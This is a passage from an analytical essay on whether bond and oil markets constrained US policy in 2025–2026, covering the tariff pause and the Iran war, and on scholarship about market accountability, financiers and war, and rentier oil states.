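Share prices plunged, and for two days investors bought Treasuries, as they usually do in a scare. The ten-year yield touched 3.86% on 4 April, down from about 4.4% in late March. Trump had been pressing for lower interest rates since his inauguration, so the fall in yields suited him. The following week the yield rose, reaching 4.5% by the morning of 9 April. That day he suspended the higher tariff rates for most countries for 90 days.

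A yield of 4.5% was only slightly above the level of two weeks earlier, but it was alarming because shares and the dollar were falling at the same time. Investors normally buy Treasuries when shares fall, and rising yields normally lift the dollar. In April 2025 neither happened. Between the start of the month and the 21st, the S&P 500 and the dollar, measured against the currencies of other rich countries, each lost more than 5%, while the ten-year yield rose by more than a tenth of a percentage point. That combination had not occurred since 1981, according to *The Treasury Market*, an article from the University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center, which polls economists.

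Britain had seen the same pattern after the Truss tax cuts. It was more unusual for the United States, because investors had responded to the crises of 2008 and 2011 by lending to the government at lower rates. If they now responded to a crisis by selling Treasuries and dollars together, the government could no longer count on cheap credit when it most needed it. Officials had good reason to worry about that even with Treasury yields at 4.5%.

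Some of the selling may have come from hedge funds that needed cash. In the basis trade, these funds exploit the small gap between the price of a Treasury and the price of a futures contract, which is an agreement to deliver the bond later at a price fixed today. A fund buys the bond, sells the futures contract and profits when the two prices converge. The gap is so small that the trade is profitable only with a lot of borrowed money. Suppose the gap is worth 0.1% after costs, or $100,000 on $100 million of bonds. A fund that puts up $2 million and borrows $98 million against the bonds earns 5% on its own money. But if its lenders get nervous and require it to put up 4% of the bonds' value instead of 2%, its $2 million will support only $50 million of bonds. It must then find another $2 million or sell half its bonds. When several funds sell, bond prices fall and lenders demand more cash.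 Falling gilt prices led to similar demands on British pension funds in 2022.

The Kent Clark Center thinks this may have happened on some days in the middle of the month, but that concern about American economic prospects was the main cause of the volatility. Almost three-quarters of the finance experts it surveyed agreed, weighted by their confidence. Their opinion is informed, but it is weaker evidence than Pinter and colleagues' comparison of individual gilts in Britain. Who was selling hardly mattered for Trump's decision. It matters more for judging what investors thought of the tariffs, because sales by funds that needed cash don't show that.

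### Did the bond market cause the pause?

Trump more or less said that the bond market had driven the pause, conceding that the jump in yields had made people "queasy". Stein (2025), a Harvard economist and former governor of the Federal Reserve, noted this remark two days later. He thought there could be "little doubt" that worries about the bond market were responsible, and pointed to weak demand at a Treasury auction as well as the rise in yields. Hoffman (2025), in *The lesson from Trump’s backtrack*, agreed. The president had not changed course when shareholders lost $10 trillion in under a week, and he was still telling Americans to "BE COOL" a few hours before the pause.

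The timing suggests that the fall in Treasuries led Trump to pause the tariffs. He held firm for days while shares fell, and changed course only when Treasuries were falling too. Most of the fall in share prices had come by 4 April, and they were only slightly lower just before the pause, so shares alone do not explain why he gave way on the 9th. But executives were also warning of a recession, and dozens of governments had asked for talks, which gave him a respectable reason to stop, so we cannot be sure what he would have done if the bond market had stayed calm. Still, the president's own explanation, the sequence of events and his long-standing interest in the ten-year yield all point to the bond market, and this is the clearest case in 2025 and 2026 of investors changing an American policy.

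The retreat was partial. The 10% tariff on nearly all trading partners stayed, and Tully reckoned that it alone was four times the average American tariff before Trump's tariff campaign began. On the day of the pause, Trump raised the new tariff on Chinese goods to 125%, or 145% including earlier tariffs. The pause did little to reassure investors. The ten-year Treasury yield fell by about 0.08 percentage points to 4.34% after the announcement, but closed at 4.48% on 11 April.

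The pause did not last either. The United States and China cut their tariffs on each other in May 2025, which brought the American rate down to 30%. In August, higher rates for individual countries came back, generally between 10% and 41%. Some were lower than in April because governments had made deals. There was no comparable sell-off. Companies and investors had had four months to prepare, and the new rates surprised few of them. The Supreme Court did more lasting damage to the policy when it ruled in February 2026 that Trump could not impose tariffs under the emergency law he had used. The government then had to pay importers back, and Trump turned to other laws for new tariffs.

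### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, almost stopped. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in mid-April, but the strait stayed largely shut until 17 June, when Trump signed an interim agreement with Iran.

The terms were generous to Iran. It could resume oil exports at once under waivers from American sanctions, and it was promised a $300 billion development programme. In return it reopened the strait, which had been open before the war, and repeated its 2015 promise not to seek nuclear weapons. Analysts at Bloomberg Economics judged that ten of the fourteen points favoured Iran and one favoured the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Trump’s fears about economy undercut US leverage in Iran talks* (2026). The two governments left Iran's nuclear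 programme to 60 days of further talks.

Trump defended the agreement the next day at the G7 summit in France. "I didn't want to see economic catastrophe," he said, adding that one could have happened if the war had continued. He was describing several pressures, only some of which came from investors.

The most serious was a physical shortage of oil. The world had lost 1.15 billion barrels of supply by mid-June, according to data from the firm Kpler cited in ynet's *Behind Trump's confession* (2026). A glut from before the war had softened the loss, but it was nearly used up. Emergency stocks in International Energy Agency countries were at their lowest since 1990, and the American emergency reserve was at a 43-year low. At Cushing, Oklahoma, a hub that supplies much of the country, the tanks were so low that the remaining oil was getting hard to pump out. Trump said American stockpiles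 could run out in about four weeks.

The pressure from this shortage came from Iran, which could keep tankers out of the strait, so it was not market discipline. Traders set the price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, which rose as high as $126.41 a barrel, but refineries would have lacked oil even if every trader had supported the war. The pressure resembled financial coercion in that a government applied it deliberately and could lift it in exchange for concessions, but Iran withheld oil instead of credit. Britain had faced a milder form of this pressure in 1956, when Egypt blocked the Suez Canal.

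Share prices did involve investors, and Trump followed them closely. He said at the summit that the stock market "shot up like a rocket" whenever peace looked likely and fell when it did not. But shares rose on hopes of peace largely because peace would bring the oil back, so it is hard to count them as a separate cause. They may have mattered mainly as a daily signal to him of what the shortage would do to the economy.

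Lenders put little pressure on Trump. ABC News reported that the ten-year yield of 4.74% on 21 August matched its highest point in more than a year, so it cannot have been higher when he signed the agreement in June. The dollar fell in April 2025 but rose during the war, which is closer to the usual pattern in a crisis, when people abroad want dollars. It may also have helped the dollar that the United States produces a lot of oil and gas, so a shortage hurts it less than it hurts Europe or Japan. In the remarks that The Straits Times and ynet reported, Trump talked about oil stocks and share prices but did not mention bonds.

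The congressional elections in November were another source of pressure. In a University of Maryland poll, 56% of Americans said the war had done American interests more harm than good. Republicans in Congress were worried, and in early June the Republican-controlled House of Representatives voted to halt the war. Voters were angry partly because of fuel prices, so this pressure also began with the shortage.

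Oil therefore looks like the main cause of the June agreement, influencing the president partly through share prices and the elections. One reason for caution is that the account comes from Trump, and a president who has signed a lopsided agreement has reason to say that the alternative was a depression, just as Eden had reason to blame the pound.

### Why the agreement did not hold

Iran said on 20 June that it was closing the strait again because of fighting between Israel and Lebanon. In July Trump declared the ceasefire over. Oil jumped 6% and American shares fell, according to CBS News' *Stocks slump, oil surges after Trump says Iran ceasefire is over*, but Trump did not retract the declaration.

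By then the pressure on him had eased. Brent had dropped below $80 in June, more because traders expected oil to return than because it had. That made a renewed confrontation look less damaging than it had a month before. Iran had its own reasons to close the strait, and the nuclear talks offered little to a government already getting sanctions relief, so it would go too far to say that calmer markets caused the breakdown. But by calming markets, the June agreement had removed one of the main reasons for keeping it.

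The costs returned over the following months. American forces struck Iranian rocket launchers on the strait at the end of August, and oil rose while shares fell (Troise, *Oil prices rise and stocks fall after US hits Iranian sites*). By 3 September crude was heading back towards $100 a barrel and diesel futures were at a record (Peck 2026, *Markets can't ignore the war anymore*). Iran stepped up its attacks on tankers in early October, and Brent reached $114 late that month, days before the elections.

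The events of that autumn make the June agreement harder to explain by the elections alone. If fear of the voters had been enough, Trump should have been more eager to settle in October, with the elections closer, than in June. Perhaps he was but Iran was not, since a president can drop a tariff alone but needs the enemy's consent to end a war. Oil at $114 a barrel may also have been bearable, whereas oil at $126 with tanks emptying had not been.

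There was still no settlement at the start of December. On 12 November, after the elections, Trump wrote that "we don't need a deal with Iran", and Brent was at about $94, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026). On 2 December Brent was at $95.75. That day a post on a markets blog, *Strait of Hormuz tensions escalate. Tanker hit. Iran threatens regional oil facilities* (Mark, 2026), reported that a tanker carrying liquefied gas had been hit near the strait and that Iranian officers were threatening oil terminals across the region.

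### The rise in Treasury yields

The war eventually made American borrowing more expensive, mostly through inflation. Higher oil prices raised the cost of living, so investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates and demanded higher yields on long-term bonds. Concern about the government's debt and better returns on foreign bonds also pushed yields up. Reuters' *Treasury Secretary Bessent doubles US long-bond buybacks* (2026) reported that in mid-August the 30-year yield reached its highest level since 2007.

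On 19 August the Treasury said it would increase its purchases of its own longer-dated bonds from a maximum of $2 billion to at least $4 billion per operation (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Announces Increased Sizes of Nominal Long-End Liquidity Support Buybacks*, 2026). In a buyback, the Treasury buys old bonds from investors before they fall due. The official purpose was to make these bonds easier to trade, but most traders thought it was to lower long-term yields, and with them the cost of mortgages.

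A Treasury buyback is much weaker than bond-buying by the Federal Reserve, because the Treasury cannot create dollars. It has to use the cash in its account or borrow, usually by selling short-term debt. If it buys back a bond due in 2051 and pays for it with a three-month bill, it owes about as much as before but must refinance that part of its debt within months. The buyback brings some relief, but leaves the government more exposed to lenders later because any further rise in short-term interest rates affects it sooner.

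The sums were also small. On 9 September the Treasury raised its buyback limit again, to $6 billion, about 0.02% of marketable Treasuries. Yields rose that day, and the ten-year yield touched 4.85%. Phillips (2026), in *Treasury buyback fails to shock and awe the bond market*, quotes a Deutsche Bank strategist saying it was as if the Treasury had "created this monster that it now has to keep feeding". Others told the Treasury to cut the deficit. CME Group calculated in *Can Treasury buyback reverse bearish sentiment in bonds* that an extra $120 billion of purchases a year, far more than the Treasury had announced in August, would equal 0.4% of its marketable debt.

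The Federal Reserve, meanwhile, moved the other way in September, raising its interest rate for the first time in three years because inflation was too high. The 1970s had shown that inflation could weaken America's protection from market pressure, and it now made a rescue like the one in March 2020 much harder to justify.

In October the United States was paying more to borrow, but it had no difficulty finding lenders. On 7 October the Treasury sold $39 billion of ten-year notes at a yield of 5.300%, the highest at such an auction since November 2000. Earlier that day the ten-year market yield had touched 5.361%, its highest since early 2002. Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury Pays Highest Borrowing Costs Since 2000* (2026) reports these figures and describes demand at the auction as robust, with the notes selling at a slightly lower yield than the market had been offering.

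Much of the rise in yields had little to do with investors' view of the American government in particular. On the day of the auction, the French ten-year yield jumped by 0.17 percentage points to 4.92% as investors sold French bonds and bought German ones. Technology companies were also borrowing heavily to build AI data centres, which gave investors more bonds to choose from. The Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee's *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury*, written by financiers who advise the government on its debt, attributed the higher yields to a stronger economy and the borrowing that went with it, disrupted energy supplies, and the Federal Reserve. Such a committee may prefer tactful explanations, but the French figures suggest it was at least partly right.

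Yields then fell because AI shares dropped sharply in October and frightened investors bought government bonds. The Treasury had little to do with the fall. By early November the ten-year yield was down to 4.84%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Slips to 4.84% Even as Fed Hike Bets Rise* (2026). Investors were again buying Treasuries in a scare, which they had stopped doing in April 2025. New inflation figures pushed the yield back up to 5.10% on 12 November. It was still at 5.07% on 2 December, when traders expected at least three more rate rises by the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Yield Hits 5.07% as Nvidia Gains Fade After Hours* (2026).

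### Did the deficit change?

The budget deficit grew by $217 billion to $1.99 trillion in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September, the largest in five years, according to Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Tariff refunds and record interest payments were among the causes. Most of that year had passed before yields rose sharply, so the figure cannot show how the government responded to them. Its borrowing plans for the following months are better evidence. The Treasury expected to borrow $618 billion from private investors between October and December and $800 billion between January and March, as Newsroom America's *Treasury Expects $618 Billion in Fourth-Quarter Borrowing, $10 Billion Below August Estimate* (2026) reported. The first estimate was lower than in August only because the Treasury had started the quarter with more cash than it expected.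 Without that, the estimate would have risen by $24 billion.

Even the changes to debt management were modest. Some banks had expected the Treasury to cut its sales of 20-year and 30-year bonds in November, since scarcer bonds should fetch a better price, but it left the sizes unchanged. It also kept the $6 billion limit on buybacks. It did soften its guidance, dropping "at least" from its earlier statement that it expected to hold auction sizes steady for "at least the next several quarters". Analysts took this as a hint of smaller sales of long bonds in 2027, according to *为削减长债标售铺路？* (2026) from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. On 17 November the Treasury bought only $1.18 billion of bonds out of a possible $6 billion. Investors had offered it $4.5 billion, compared with more than $10 billion in each of the previous seven operations, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Buys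 $1.18 Billion in Long-Term Bonds* (2026).

The government could put off anything harder because no single auction raised its interest bill enough to force a tax increase. In January 2026 the ten-year yield had been about 4.3%. Selling $39 billion of notes at 5.3% instead costs roughly an extra $390 million a year, or about 0.02% of the deficit. The extra cost grows as the government refinances more of its debt, and net interest had already risen 11% in the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Budget Office figures in *Federal budget deficit hits $2T as national debt costs surge* (Revell, 2026).

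### What can markets stop?

The speed of a sell-off seems to matter more than the level of yields. In April 2025 the ten-year yield rose to 4.5% in a few days while the dollar fell, and policy changed that same week. In October 2026 the yield was 0.8 percentage points higher than that after climbing for several months, and the government responded mainly by buying back a few billion dollars of bonds. A sudden jump can bankrupt funds and close off credit, and nobody knows where it will end, whereas a slow rise gives everyone, including politicians, time to adjust.

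The kind of policy matters at least as much. Trump had imposed the April tariffs alone and could suspend them the same way. Investors knew exactly what they feared, and he could expect some relief in the markets within hours of a suspension. The threatened tariffs over Greenland were just as easy to drop. A budget deficit results from tax and spending laws that Congress has passed over decades, and most of the money goes to things voters want. Ending a war also depends on the enemy. Yields and oil prices were both high in October 2026, partly because of the fighting, but it continued. This record suggests that investors are most likely to stop a policy that is new and sudden and that one person can call off.

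Concessions to markets also tend to be short-lived. In 1956 Humphrey could withhold the money until Britain promised to leave Egypt, and he could have cut it off if the troops had stayed. Bond investors cannot set such conditions, and once prices recover they have little reason to check whether the government has kept its new policy. The 90-day pause gave way to new tariffs within four months, and the ceasefire that Trump said had saved the economy lasted only weeks after he signed the June agreement.

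Three episodes under a president who watches prices unusually closely are thin evidence about dominant states in general, but they fit Grant and Keohane's later wording, which allows that markets sometimes restrain a great power, though not consistently. The restraint may also weaken as investors come to expect it. After April 2025 investors talked about a "Trump put", the belief that he would reverse a policy if it did enough damage to markets. Anyone who believes that has less reason to sell when he announces another damaging policy, so prices fall less and he has less reason to reverse it. Something similar happened on 7 October 2026, when yields fell after the auction. One fund manager told Dow Jones that investors were buying because they expected the government to force yields down.

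## Whom do markets protect when they restrain a state?

Investors who restrain a state are usually protecting the value of what they own. In April 2025 this helped foreign exporters, because the tariffs that would have hurt them also frightened people who owned American shares and bonds. When a policy harms outsiders without threatening to raise inflation, reduce profits or prevent repayment, investors have no financial reason to object, and some may gain from it.

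### What do bond investors watch?

In the 1990s, several scholars argued that financial markets disliked left-wing governments and made it hard for them to carry out their programmes. Layna Mosley, a political scientist at Princeton, began studying whether investors really held that view. Mosley (2019), in *Room to Move*, recalls writing to professional investors and interviewing those who agreed to meet her, mainly in London and Frankfurt, in the first half of 1997. She did more interviews in the autumn of 1998, after the Asian financial crisis, and used statistics to compare the interest rates that governments paid with their policies and economic results.

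Layna Mosley reported in a 2000 article and in her book *Global Capital and National Governments* (2003) that investors in the bonds of rich democracies concentrated on a few broad figures, above all inflation and the budget deficit. They gave much less attention to how a government divided its spending or which party was in power. A government could therefore pay for generous pensions without a penalty from investors if it kept inflation and its deficit low. Investors examined poorer countries much more closely, because those countries were more likely to default and the details of their policies could affect repayment.

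Those broad figures do not include harm to foreigners. If the United States cancelled $10 billion of foreign aid, people who relied on it might lose food or medicine, but the annual deficit of about $2 trillion would shrink by 0.5%, which would if anything give investors a small reason to pay more for Treasuries. Mosley's contrast between rich and poor countries also suggests that investors look least closely at the policies of dominant states, which can do the most damage abroad.

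Some investors never answered Mosley's letters, and she did not record the interviews. She later wished she had reported more about who refused to meet her. But the interviews and the statistics agreed, so a few untypical conversations are unlikely to have misled her. The larger limitation is that she asked about welfare states, so the conclusion about outsiders is an inference from what investors said they watched. Nobody in her study had to choose between earning a good return and avoiding a clear wrong to foreigners.

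In *Exorbitant Politics?* (November 2025), Mosley writes that investors tend to offer lower interest rates to governments that publish reliable data, obey their own laws and leave their central banks alone, all of which helps lenders predict whether they will be repaid. By her account, the Trump administration had damaged all three practices by dismissing the official in charge of the jobs figures, trying to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, and withholding foreign aid that Congress had approved. Investors had nevertheless "remained relatively sanguine". They put pressure on France, Japan and Britain over their budgets but did little to defend the rule of law in the United States, because they saw no alternative to the dollar.

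Most of the people who lost American aid lived abroad. An investor might have worried that a president who ignored Congress on aid would ignore it on other parts of the budget, but that worry concerns the budget, not the people who needed the aid. Treasury yields rose steeply in 2026, after Mosley wrote, but largely because of inflation and heavy borrowing, both on her original short list.

### Do financiers prevent wars?

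War could be an exception, since it tends to raise debt and inflation and disrupt trade. In *Appeasing Bankers*, Kirshner (2008) argues that bankers dread war for this reason, because they value economic stability above almost everything else, and not because they are pacifists. His cases include the Spanish-American War of 1898, Japan and France between the world wars, the United States in the early Cold War, and Britain's war over the Falkland Islands in 1982. Financiers urged caution in all of them, even when it went against their own political interests. British bankers, for example, failed to support Margaret Thatcher over the Falklands, although she was their ally.

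The cases are better evidence of what bankers want than of their power to restrain states. The United States still went to war with Spain, and Britain with Argentina. In Japan the army prevailed over the financiers, and in 1936 rebel officers murdered the finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, who had tried to limit military spending.

Finance had more influence in interwar France, but the result did not protect outsiders. Kirshner thinks French bankers, afraid of war, opposed an assertive foreign policy when the country needed one. If he is right, their caution made it easier for Germany to threaten neighbours such as Czechoslovakia and Poland. Whether outsiders benefit when financiers restrain a state depends on what the state would otherwise have done.

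*The Peaceful Conspiracy* (2012), by Marc Flandreau and Juan Flores, describes bankers who had more leverage over governments. In the nineteenth century a government that wanted to borrow in London usually needed an underwriter, a bank that would organise the sale of its bonds. Investors trusted a few houses, such as the Rothschilds, to sell them safe bonds. War made default more likely, and a default would damage the reputation of the house that had sold the bonds, so the leading underwriters had a motive to discourage war. A government that quarrelled with them could not easily find another bank of the same standing.

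A modern Treasury auction gives lenders much less of this kind of influence. *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* (Keohane, 2003) uses Albert Hirschman's distinction between "voice", which means demanding a change, and "exit", which means leaving. Investors mostly use exit. A Rothschild could tell a minister that he would not lend if there was a war. A fund that dislikes American foreign policy can skip the next auction, but another fund will probably buy the bonds at a slightly lower price, and the Treasury may never learn why the first one stayed away.

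Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) analyzes statistics on military disputes between pairs of countries after the Second World War. It finds that pairs with developed economies and open capital markets were less likely to get into disputes. Once Gartzke allowed for these factors and for how similar the two countries' interests were, democracy no longer had a clear effect of its own.

Part of his explanation is that investors can make a leader's threats more believable. If the leader of a country with open markets threatens war, investors may pull out their money. A leader who persists anyway shows that the threat is serious, and the other side can then give way before any fighting starts. This mechanism does not restrain the leader. It may save lives, but a weak country facing a dominant state could still lose its territory or trade without a battle.

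Allan Dafoe reanalysed Gartzke's data in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace* (2011) and found that the effect of democracy returned when he used different statistical methods. This weakens Gartzke's claim about democracy more than his claim about markets. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because countries that expect peace are more willing to open their capital markets. And an average over many pairs of countries is weak evidence about the most powerful state, which can attack a weak one with modest losses.

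### How credit makes war easier

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed that states should not borrow to pay for conflicts with each other. He did not object to borrowing for roads, new settlements or stores of grain. But he thought credit gave a government a war fund larger than other states could save up, because it could spend now and tax later. This removed an obstacle to war, since rulers no longer had to ask their subjects to pay for it at the outset. He also pointed out that a state that borrowed too much would eventually go bankrupt and hurt other states that had done nothing wrong. In his view, this entitled them to unite against it.

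Kant's argument, made with Britain in mind, also applies well to the United States, which issues the dollar. Mosley writes that cheap credit let the United States maintain high military spending without high taxes, and that its financial and geopolitical power strengthened each other. President Johnson had to seek a tax increase during the Vietnam War, but later presidents have rarely had to do the same.

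Matthew DiGiuseppe tested the general idea in *The Fiscal Autonomy of Deciders* (2015) by comparing governments' creditworthiness with their record of starting military disputes. He found that governments with better credit were more likely to start them. He argues that a leader who can borrow can pay for a confrontation without raising taxes or cutting other programmes, and so keeps the support of people who would have objected to either.

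Creditworthy states also tend to be richer and better armed, and statistical controls may not remove that difference entirely. A bias in the other direction is also possible, because lenders mark down countries they expect to fight, which would make good credit seem more conducive to peace than it is. DiGiuseppe found the opposite pattern despite this, which makes his result somewhat more persuasive.

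His finding is compatible with Kirshner's. A banker can dislike a war and still lend to the government fighting it, because a bond does not specify how the government will use the money and the banker mainly cares whether the government will repay. A state with excellent credit can therefore ignore its bankers' advice and still borrow from them.

The months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq offer a more direct test of how investors respond when a dominant state prepares for war. The effect of war risk on prices is difficult to isolate because shares, bonds and oil affect one another and respond to other news. In *The Effects of War Risk on U.S. Financial Markets* (2005), Roberto Rigobon and Brian Sack therefore compared days that brought important news about Iraq with days that did not. Other influences on prices should have been about as strong on both kinds of day, so Rigobon and Sack could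 estimate the effect of war risk from the extra movement on days with war news and the way prices moved together on those days.

They found that a higher risk of war lowered share prices, weakened the dollar, raised the price of oil and made borrowing more expensive for riskier companies. War risk accounted for a considerable part of the movement in these prices over the ten weeks before the invasion. But it also lowered Treasury yields, because nervous investors bought government bonds. The government that was about to invade Iraq could therefore borrow more cheaply.

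Shareholders and weaker companies had a financial reason to oppose the war, but people who already owned Treasuries gained from the fear of it. The war with Iran in 2026 did eventually raise Treasury yields, through inflation. Lenders are therefore most likely to penalise a dominant state for a war that causes inflation or lasts long enough to swell its debt. A short war against a poor country with little oil might cost lenders nothing, no matter how many people it killed.

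### Is market pressure a form of accountability?

Market accountability fits poorly with Grant and Keohane's requirement that both sides accept a standard and the right of one to judge the other by it. Investors and governments share a rough standard about debt, since a borrower promises to repay and a lender may complain if it does not. They share no such standard about how a state treats foreigners, and the United States has never accepted that its bondholders may judge its wars.

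Keohane wrote in 2003 that people who hold a government to account say they ought to have influence over it. If they exercise power without claiming a right to do so, he wrote, the relationship is not one of accountability. A pension fund that sells Treasuries because it expects inflation makes no such claim. In the same article, however, Keohane counted markets among eight mechanisms of accountability, while conceding that demands for an explanation may not be important to how market accountability works.

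Richard Stewart, a legal scholar, did not want to count markets as a form of accountability. He reserved the word for arrangements that specify who must answer to whom, require an account, and give somebody the right to evaluate it and impose a penalty. He put markets, along with peer pressure and reputation, among "other responsiveness-promoting measures". Keohane (2006), in *Memo for the November 17 Accountability Workshop*, replied that nobody can prove a definition correct, and that it would be more useful to separate "specific" from "diffuse" accountability. He placed the two on a continuum, according to how much those judging the powerful can do by giving or withholding resources. At the strong end, they can remove someone from office. Markets provide diffuse accountability, which usually constrains people in power but leaves them in place.

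Keohane allowed that a normally weak mechanism can sometimes be the stronger one. Investors could not dismiss Liz Truss, but they helped create a crisis in which her own party forced her out.

Keohane thought his disagreement with Stewart was not very important in substance, and he was probably right if the question is how much pressure markets exert. The disagreement matters more for outsiders, because people with a recognized right to judge can also be expected to judge consistently, while investors have no such duty. Investors punished Trump's tariffs in April 2025 but not when many of them returned that August, although the second round was not much better than the first for a foreign factory that lost its American customers.

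MacDonald (2018), in *Accountability in Global Economic Governance*, is more accommodating. She defines accountability as an entitlement to question, direct, sanction or constrain someone else, and notes that bondholders already hold governments to account for activities they help finance. She describes "proxies", such as campaign groups, that hold the powerful to account on behalf of people who lack the information or power to do it themselves. She warns that a proxy's interests may differ from those of the people it claims to represent, especially when those people never authorised it.

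If investors are proxies for outsiders, they are especially hard for outsiders to hold to account, because they never promised to act for them. A campaign group at least says it is acting for the people harmed, and those people can publicly disown it.

### Whose losses count?

An investor's influence depends on how much money they can move. Somebody who sells $10 billion of Treasuries puts a million times as much on the market as somebody who sells $10,000, and a person with no savings has no influence. Keohane (2006), in *Accountability in World Politics*, says that financial markets are "controlled by the rich" and constrain democratic governments in an undemocratic way.

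Foreigners own about 30% of Treasuries, but these owners are mostly central banks, banks, insurers and funds. A Danish teacher has a small indirect stake through a pension fund, while most people in a country that the United States might bomb have a smaller stake or none.

Owners may even profit from harm to others. Grant and Keohane observe that shareholders have little reason to object when a company gains at the expense of outsiders. The same is true of lenders to a state, and some have gained from the use of force. In December 1902 Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela's ports, partly to make it pay debts owed to their citizens. The three powers were acting partly for these creditors rather than being restrained by them.

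The German sociologist Wolfgang Streeck makes a related complaint in *Buying Time* (2014), that an indebted democracy answers to its creditors as well as its citizens. Citizens vote every few years and expect public services, while creditors decide at every bond auction whether to lend, and expect repayment. When the two conflict, a government that needs to borrow may cut services to keep its creditors' confidence. Streeck was writing about citizens, but foreigners who own no bonds are in a worse position because they belong to neither group.

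Keohane offers a partial defence of creditors. Democracies tend to borrow for the benefit of current voters and leave the debt to people who are too young to vote or not yet born. Lenders may limit this abuse by charging more as the debt grows. Here markets protect people who have no vote, because lenders and future taxpayers both lose when a government borrows recklessly. Once the debt exists, however, the lender wants full repayment, while the taxpayer might be better off if the government defaulted or let inflation reduce the debt.

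Keohane thinks consumer markets are more democratic than financial markets, because a boycott needs many ordinary buyers. But those buyers are mostly a transnational middle class, and they usually target companies with famous brands. Foreigners can also refuse to buy a country's exports or go there on holiday, but a fall in whiskey sales, for example, is a greater threat to the distillers than to their government.

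### Can an unfair check still prevent harm?

For outsiders with few other protections, an arbitrary restraint on a state may be much better than none. In April 2025, a Vietnamese manufacturer faced an American tariff of 46%, and the pause gave it three more months of sales at a much lower tariff. The manufacturer benefited whether or not investors had a right to judge Trump or were thinking of Vietnam.

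This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses market pressure as undemocratic. But it does not show that the pressure is reliable, because relief lasts only while outsiders and investors face losses from the same policy.

Investors can also push a government towards policies that hurt outsiders. When a state is under pressure to borrow less, foreign aid is tempting to cut because the people who receive it cannot vote. In February 2025 the British government decided to pay for more defence spending by reducing aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income, instead of borrowing the money. Concern about borrowing was only one reason for the decision, but the case shows that aid recipients are likely to lose when a government reassures its lenders.

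Markets can also put pressure on a government through its own voters. Mosley reports that across a large sample of countries, incumbents became less popular after credit rating agencies downgraded their country's debt. Keohane argues that foreign criticism of a powerful democracy works best when it gives arguments and moral support to opponents inside the country. A sell-off may similarly help people who already oppose a war or a tariff by giving them an argument about mortgages and pensions that could persuade voters who do not care what happens abroad.

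People without a vote can sometimes make their mistreatment expensive for investors. In the summer of 1985, while the South African government was using emergency powers against protests by the black majority, Chase Manhattan, a large American bank, stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers. Other banks followed, the currency fell sharply, and the government froze repayments on much of its foreign debt. Chase was under pressure from campaigners at home, but it mainly feared losing its money, and the protesters had helped to create that fear by making the country harder to govern. Iran did something comparable in 2026 when it kept tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz. Most outsiders have no such leverage, and their suffering may never affect bond prices.

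## How do states behave when they do not need lenders?

Some governments borrow little, usually because they sell oil. If the need to borrow strongly restrained states, these governments should be more aggressive than others. They do start more military disputes on average, but nearly all of the difference comes from oil exporters with revolutionary governments. The most important exception is Russia, which saved for years to protect itself from financial pressure and then invaded Ukraine.

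### Rentier states

Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the idea of a rentier state to a 1970 essay on Iran by the economist Hossein Mahdavy. He used the term for a state whose treasury directly receives large payments from foreigners, such as oil revenue. He observed that such a government can grow without taxing its citizens, which makes it more independent of them and gives it money to bribe or coerce its opponents. Later writers summed this up as "no representation without taxation".

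Oil income also reduces a state's need to bargain with lenders. Suppose a government spends $50 billion a year, earns $40 billion from oil, raises $8 billion in tax and borrows $2 billion. If lenders stop lending, it has to cut spending by only 4%. But if the oil price halves, it loses $20 billion. A rentier state can therefore have little need for lenders without being fully self-sufficient, because it still depends heavily on its customers. Kant objected to government credit because it let rulers fight wars without first asking their subjects to pay, and a ruler with enough oil income does not have to ask lenders either.

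### Does oil make governments less accountable?

Countries usually become more democratic as they get richer. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) examined whether oil wealth is an exception. Drawing on the hundreds of studies that followed, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) concludes that oil wealth helps authoritarian governments survive. Its effect on existing democracies is much less clear.

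Between 1960 and 1979, dictatorships with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies. After 1979, those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so as those with it. Ross's explanation is that most oil-rich developing countries nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s, so money that had gone to foreign companies now went to the government. On this account, oil wealth does not free a ruler until the state can collect it. The same may be true of income from AI, most of which goes first to private companies.

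Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the whole finding in 2011. They argued that oil-rich countries might be undemocratic for some older reason, such as a weak state, that also affects how much oil they pump. They therefore tested whether individual countries became less democratic as their oil income grew between 1800 and 2006, and found no such tendency. Andersen and Ross replied that pooling two centuries hides an effect that began only around 1980, and that the result reverses when the statistical model treats the years after 1980 separately. There is also evidence that bad government reduces oil production, because companies avoid investing in unstable dictatorships. That would make the link between oil and dictatorship look weaker than it is.

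Smith and Waldner accept that oil affects politics but think the harm is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They argue that survivorship bias distorts the evidence from the small Gulf principalities, since researchers can study only the states that lasted. After correcting for this bias, they find no general oil curse. Mexico and Indonesia became democracies despite their oil. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning showing that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise than those without.

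Critics have shown that oil does not have the same effect everywhere, but they have done less to weaken the claim that governments answer more to people who pay for them. Ross describes a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia's Blora district, in which those who experienced taxation monitored their officials more closely, while those who experienced a windfall did not. Results from villages may not apply to national governments, but an experiment avoids the difficulty of separating cause from effect in comparisons between countries.

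### Oil exporters and military conflict

The evidence so far concerns how these states treat their citizens. More direct evidence on how they treat outsiders comes from Jeff Colgan's *Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (2010), which used data on 170 countries from 1945 to 2001. Colgan classed a country as a petrostate in any year when its net oil exports brought in at least 10% of GDP, which gave him 31 petrostates. He then counted militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, in anything from a minor incident to a full war.

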